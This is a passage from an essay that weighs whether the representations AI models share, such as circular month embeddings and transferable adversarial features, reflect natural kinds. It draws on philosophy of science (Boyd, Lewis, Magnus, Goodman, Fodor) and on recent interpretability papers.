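No comparison so far has removed every shared cause of similarity between models. Even if some similarity would remain after every correction, it could reflect the world, what people write, or the small part of the world that people record. These possibilities are easiest to tell apart in a case where researchers have worked out mathematically why the similarity arises.

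### A circle of months

Language models often represent the twelve months as points on a circle, in calendar order. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces this circle to how often words occur together. The paper starts with word-embedding models, older and simpler systems that give each word a single vector and learn only which words appear near each other. In these models, the inner product of two words' vectors approximates their pointwise mutual information (PMI).

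In English Wikipedia, the PMI of two months depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year. Suppose the same is true of the seasons, and each season has a PMI of 1 with itself, 0 with the seasons next to it and −1 with the opposite one. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), for spring to winter, have these inner products, and every other solution is a rotation or mirror image of this one. Any model whose season vectors have these inner products therefore puts the seasons on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove a general version, in which the months' coordinates follow sine and cosine waves. The predicted shapes also match the internal representations of large language models, though the proof doesn't cover those models.

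So a simple statistic of the text could explain the circle, but direct co-occurrence between months isn't needed to produce it. When the researchers deleted every co-occurrence of two months from a table of 25,000 words and computed new vectors with 1,000 entries, the months (leaving out May, which is also a verb) still formed a circle in the right order. This works because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the reverse. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

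### The structure of reality

Huh and colleagues compare their hypothesis to convergent realism, the view in philosophy of science that successive theories get closer to the truth. A realist would say the months form a circle because the Earth orbits the Sun and the seasons repeat. The deletion experiment supports this, because the circle doesn't depend specifically on how people write about months, and writing about skiing and beaches follows the same cycle.

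The best general argument for realism is that the same representation helps with many different tasks. Forecasting a harvest and pricing a ski holiday have little in common except that both depend on the seasons, so a representation that helps with both probably tracks the seasons themselves.

But people can agree on a successful theory that is wrong. In *Less Work for Theories of Natural Kinds*, Slater gives the example of early researchers who thought electricity was a fluid. Sharing this mistaken theory let them do much more detailed experiments than a divided field could have done.

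Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, separate five claims that they think Huh and colleagues treat as one: that models share a structure, that they share more of it over time, that the structure is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it represents the fundamental level of reality. They accept that the structure exists, reject the claim that it is fundamental, and take no position on the rest. One of their arguments is that models also have similar representations of things that don't exist. "Dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings, and its Portuguese counterpart has the same neighbours. Another is that some qualities depend on the observer. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one.

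The concept of a dragon is a real problem for the idealised derivation by Huh and colleagues, which assumes that every text records an event in the world. But a concept can be natural without being fundamental. Gold is made of protons, neutrons and electrons, yet the concept of gold still marks a real division in the world. The important question for natural concepts is whether the shared structure is accurate, and Ramidi and Scharp leave that open.

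Wentworth offers a different argument for realism, based on the fact that scientists can repeat experiments. If every detail of distant objects affected a laboratory experiment, nobody could repeat one. Most information about distant objects must therefore be irrelevant to the experiment, and a short summary must contain the rest. On this view, the summary is a fact about the world, and any learner that predicts distant things has a reason to use it. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem makes some of this argument precise, but only for learners that divide the world into the same parts.

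A critic can reply that the observer chooses the level of detail. In classical physics, for example, the entropy of a gas depends on the size of the cells into which one divides its possible states. But changing the cell size only adds a constant to the entropy of a fixed amount of gas, so the entropy differences that determine how an engine behaves stay the same. Temperature raises a similar worry because it has no single microscopic basis. A gas of molecules and a box of radiation can both have a temperature, but they can also exchange heat until their temperatures are equal, which seems more like a reason to think that temperature is real.

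### Statistics with no step to realism

*Reality and Practice*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, accepts that models are converging but argues that nothing about ultimate reality follows. The mathematics in the Platonic paper compares only relations between inputs, and the ideal learner ends up with a table of co-occurrence statistics. The Platonic interpretation goes beyond this mathematics. Huh and colleagues partly anticipated the point, noting that an "event" in their derivation could be just a label that indexes observations, with no physical meaning.

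*Reality and Practice* offers an alternative based on Wittgenstein's later philosophy. On this view, categories are useful compressions whose members have overlapping resemblances instead of one shared essence. Pictures and words match because people use both while dealing with the same physical constraints. The geometry that models share therefore reflects human practice at one point in time, and that practice keeps changing.

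This reading works best for concepts that change when their objects don't. *Scientific enquiry and natural kinds* (Magnus, 2012) discusses astronomers' 2006 decision to define "planet" in a way that excludes Pluto. A model trained only on older text would presumably group Pluto with the planets, and one trained on newer text would place it elsewhere, though Pluto itself is the same.

The main reply is that co-occurrence statistics have causes. Ramidi and Scharp quote the researcher Anders Søgaard, who points out that words used together tend to refer to things that people experience together, such as mountains, trails and camping. In the months experiment, the co-occurrence table alone doesn't explain why thousands of its entries follow one pattern, but a single hidden variable, the time of year, does.

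But this reply has to be made separately for each concept. The days of the week also form a circle in language models, and the same mathematics explains it, but the cause is a seven-day week that people invented. The geometry alone can't show whether a cycle comes from an orbit or a convention.

### The world at a human scale

Even if the world causes the statistics, models may learn about only a narrow part of it. Ordinary cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at things they find interesting. Satellites and medical scanners extend the range, but people designed them using human theories and chose what to measure. Vision and language models might therefore agree because both learned from records of the same human-scale world. A model trained only on quantum simulations might develop concepts that have no counterpart in photographs of dogs and chairs.

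*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the work on months to other symmetries and derives a spherical arrangement of celestial objects that researchers had recently found in large language models. If the sphere records directions in the sky, it shows how the stars look from Earth, so two stars in the same constellation can be close together on it but very far apart in space.

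A realist can accept all of this, because selection affects which concepts a model learns, not whether those concepts are accurate. If people photographed birds but never beetles, models would have no concept of a beetle, but that would be no reason to doubt that birds exist. Similarly, the direction of a star is a real fact, even though it depends on where the observer is.

There is some evidence of convergence beyond everyday objects. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models with different inputs, architectures and training tasks had significantly similar representations, and the similarity increased as their performance improved. Convergence is therefore unlikely to be limited to photographs and prose.

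The agreement is weaker evidence that the models are independent of human theories. Four of the five test collections contain structures computed with density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating how electrons behave. Models trained on similar calculations may agree partly because they learned the same approximation. Comparing their predictions with laboratory measurements would help show how much of the agreement comes from the approximation. Agreement among models of matter also does not show that they share concepts with models of everyday scenes.

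### Overlapping perceptual worlds

Koepke and colleagues' view that vision and language models have overlapping *Umwelten* allows for more difference between models. In Uexküll's account, a tick lives in a world of heat and a bat in a world of echoes, and the two worlds may share little. The best evidence for applying this to models is that models of the same kind have closely matching structure that the other kind doesn't share, which suggests the difference isn't noise. This is hard to explain if all good models are approaching one complete representation.

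Differences between models' representations are easier to explain if the world has many real divisions. A vision model may match cars by pose and a language model by make, but both are real properties of cars. Magnus makes a similar point about Plato's image of carving nature at its joints. A butcher cuts up a pig for one purpose, but a biologist studying its cells and a biochemist studying its molecules each divide it differently. The two scientists' divisions are equally natural, and no single inquiry could follow all of nature's divisions.

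The *Umwelt* view is a good objection to the idea that all models converge on a single endpoint, but not to the existence of natural concepts. It also means two models can differ without either being wrong.

### What a shared feature is about

All of these readings assume that we can tell what a feature represents. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that we can't learn this from similarity between models. They use the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state in an animal's brain occurs when the animal sees a dog, but also when it sees a horse in bad light. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dog, or horse in bad light" and never be mistaken. A list of everything that causes the state fits both descriptions.

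A second animal with similar eyes would respond to the same horse, so agreement between the two animals doesn't help determine what the response represents. Similarly, a "dog" latent in a language model could represent dogs, words for dogs, or the kinds of conversation in which people mention dogs. These usually occur together, so finding the latent in a thousand models could still leave open which of them it represents.

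Ramidi and Scharp use a related puzzle by Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before 2050, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every green emerald seen so far is also grue. So a feature that responds to emeralds in existing text fits "green" and "grue" equally well in every model that has it.

The width artefact found by Gröger and colleagues is different from the disjunction problem, although Landau and Keren consider it a practical example. Shuffling the captions can show how much agreement is due to chance. But dogs and the word "dog" do not occur together by chance, so no correction for chance will separate them.

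On one influential theory of representation, a state represents whatever it has the function of responding to. If a brain state evolved to help an animal deal with dogs, a horse that triggers it causes an error. A standard objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. Swampman has no evolutionary history, so on this theory none of its states would represent anything. Language models have no evolutionary history either, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise from learning and feedback, if a state reliably helps the system succeed. He also considers how later parts of the system use the state.

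For language models, this means studying what a feature does as well as what activates it. For example, the "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap found responds to two unrelated topics but adds the same name for both, so it plausibly represents the name.

A latent's function doesn't fully settle what it represents, because language models are trained to predict words. A latent that makes "bark" and "leash" more likely could represent dogs or just a style of talking about them. One could test this with, for example, a description of a dog that avoids all the usual vocabulary. If the latent still fires, and later layers use it to answer questions about the animal, that would be evidence that it represents dogs.

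### Winter, weekends and Scorpios

Knowing what a feature represents doesn't settle whether the concept is natural. Philosophers have several accounts of naturalness, and a concept that models share may be natural on one account but not on another. For example, models might share the concepts of winter and the weekend, but the seasons come from the Earth's orbit and the weekend from human custom.

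Richard Boyd held that a natural kind is a cluster of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. No single property has to be essential. Winter is a cluster of short days, low temperatures and bare trees, and the tilt of the Earth's axis keeps these together in temperate regions. The weekend is a cluster of closed offices, quiet roads and full cinemas, and laws and habits keep these together. If social mechanisms count, the weekend is a natural kind too.

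David Lewis thought that a few fundamental properties, such as mass and charge, are perfectly natural, and that other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of the fundamental ones. By this standard, winter is fairly natural, and the weekend is less so because its definition has to mention people and their institutions. Being born under Scorpio is also fairly natural, because it only requires the Sun to be in a certain part of the sky at birth. A property can therefore have a short physical definition and still be useless for predicting someone's character.

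Lewis's account also offers an answer to the puzzle about grue. If people's use of a word fits several meanings, the word refers to the most natural one, so "green" means green rather than grue. The same rule might apply to a model's features, but comparing models can't show which properties are more natural, because that ranking has to come from the world. Ramidi and Scharp point out that one can also define "green" in terms of "grue" and a matching word, "bleen". Whether "green" or "grue" has the shorter definition depends on the terms one starts with.

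Magnus considers a category a natural kind for a domain if successful science of that domain can't do without it. On this view, kinds are relative to a domain but not imaginary, because the world determines which categories that science needs.

Eliminativists would drop the notion of natural kinds altogether. Slater describes Ian Hacking's argument that the study of natural kinds has split into too many rival theories to have a real subject, but finds it weak, since researchers once disagreed about electricity too. Papale and Montminy make a stronger objection in *Natural Kinds*. Defenders of natural kinds usually argue that certain categories are useful in science and must therefore match real divisions in nature. Papale and Montminy reply that a category can help people explain things without matching such a division.

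| Account | Winter | Weekend | Born under Scorpio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd: properties held together by a mechanism | Natural | Natural, if social mechanisms count | Not natural, because no traits cluster |
| Lewis: short definition in fundamental terms | Fairly natural | Much less natural | Fairly natural, but useless |
| Magnus: indispensable to a successful science | Natural for ecology | Plausibly natural for the study of traffic | Not natural for psychology |
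| Eliminativist | Useful | Useful | Not useful for predicting character |

The weekend is a social invention, but it also creates patterns outside text. Even a driver who has lost track of the days will find the roads quieter on a Sunday morning. The traits in the Scorpio stereotype, by contrast, cluster only in astrology columns. Language models could learn both concepts equally well.

None of these accounts mentions how many learners have a concept, so agreement between models can only be indirect evidence, for example that some properties really cluster. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the models could have found the same cluster in the text alone.

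### Predictive features that people cannot see

Models can also share features that don't correspond to any human concept. Adversarial examples show this most clearly. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) argues that such examples exploit "non-robust" features, patterns that predict an image's class but that a tiny change to the image can reverse. These patterns occur in ordinary photographs, but people can't make sense of them.

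To test whether different networks learn the same patterns, researchers slightly altered images so that a standard network, ResNet-50, misclassified them, then labelled each image with the wrong class ResNet-50 had chosen. In one version, every image of a given class received the same wrong label. If cats are always labelled as dogs, for example, a new network that relies on the visible cat will learn to call cats "dogs" and will fail on ordinary photographs. To do well on ordinary photographs, it has to learn the subtle patterns that the alterations added.

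Ilyas and colleagues trained networks with five different architectures on these images and measured their accuracy on ordinary test images. Architectures with higher accuracy were also fooled more often, when trained normally, by adversarial examples made for the original network. This is good evidence that networks of different designs learn some of the same non-robust features. If convergence were enough to make a concept natural, these features would count as natural concepts.

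Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, asks whether such features are worth scientific study or are just by-products of how deep networks process data. Both are possible. Suppose several networks detect a disease from a faint pattern in X-rays that no doctor can see. They might agree equally well whether the pattern comes from an early change in the tissue or from a scanner at a hospital with unusually sick patients. A pattern caused by the tissue change should also predict the results of a biopsy, while one caused by the scanner will stop predicting the disease when the hospital replaces the scanner.

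*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some non-robust features can be entangled with robust features, which respond to things people recognise. It distinguishes these entangled features from non-robust features that depend on artefacts in the dataset and have no connection with robust ones. An adversarial change might then work partly by disturbing something related to a familiar shape or texture. If so, some shared non-robust features would be easier to interpret, though they still wouldn't be human concepts.

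### Features found in only one model

A feature that exists in only one model can still be a real property of that model. The latent for Communist Party positions affects Qwen's answers whether or not Llama has a counterpart. To show that other single-model features are real, researchers need steering experiments and repeated runs with different seeds, not just a plausible label.

It is harder to show that a feature found in only one model captures something real. Still, some such features must exist if models improve by learning new distinctions, since the first model to learn a distinction will be the only one that has it until others learn it too. Magnus notes that Socrates knew about Mars and Jupiter but not about Uranus and Neptune. Uranus and Neptune were just as real before anyone had a concept of them.

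How much a missing feature counts against a concept being natural depends on which models lack it. In the earlier calculation with a prior of 0.2, finding a concept in one model raised the probability that it is natural to 0.43. If an equally capable second model lacks the concept, the probability falls to 0.10, because that model had a 0.9 chance of learning it if it is natural and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. Suppose instead that ten much weaker models lack it, and each had a 0.05 chance of learning it if it is natural and a 0.02 chance if it isn't. If their results are independent, the probability falls only to 0.35.

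A rule that keeps only the features all models share would discard whatever the best model alone has learned. It would also discard features that appear in only some kinds of data. A car's pose, for example, may be prominent in the representations of vision models but hardly appear in those of language models, because captions rarely mention it. Pose is still a real, measurable property of the car.

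Measurement is also the best test for a feature that only one model has. If a protein model groups molecules in a way no other model does, chemists can check whether the members share properties that weren't used to find the group, such as how they bind to a drug. Shared properties would be better evidence of a real kind than finding the same group in ten models trained on the same database. Finding none would suggest that the grouping is an artifact of the model, though chemists might also have tested the wrong properties.
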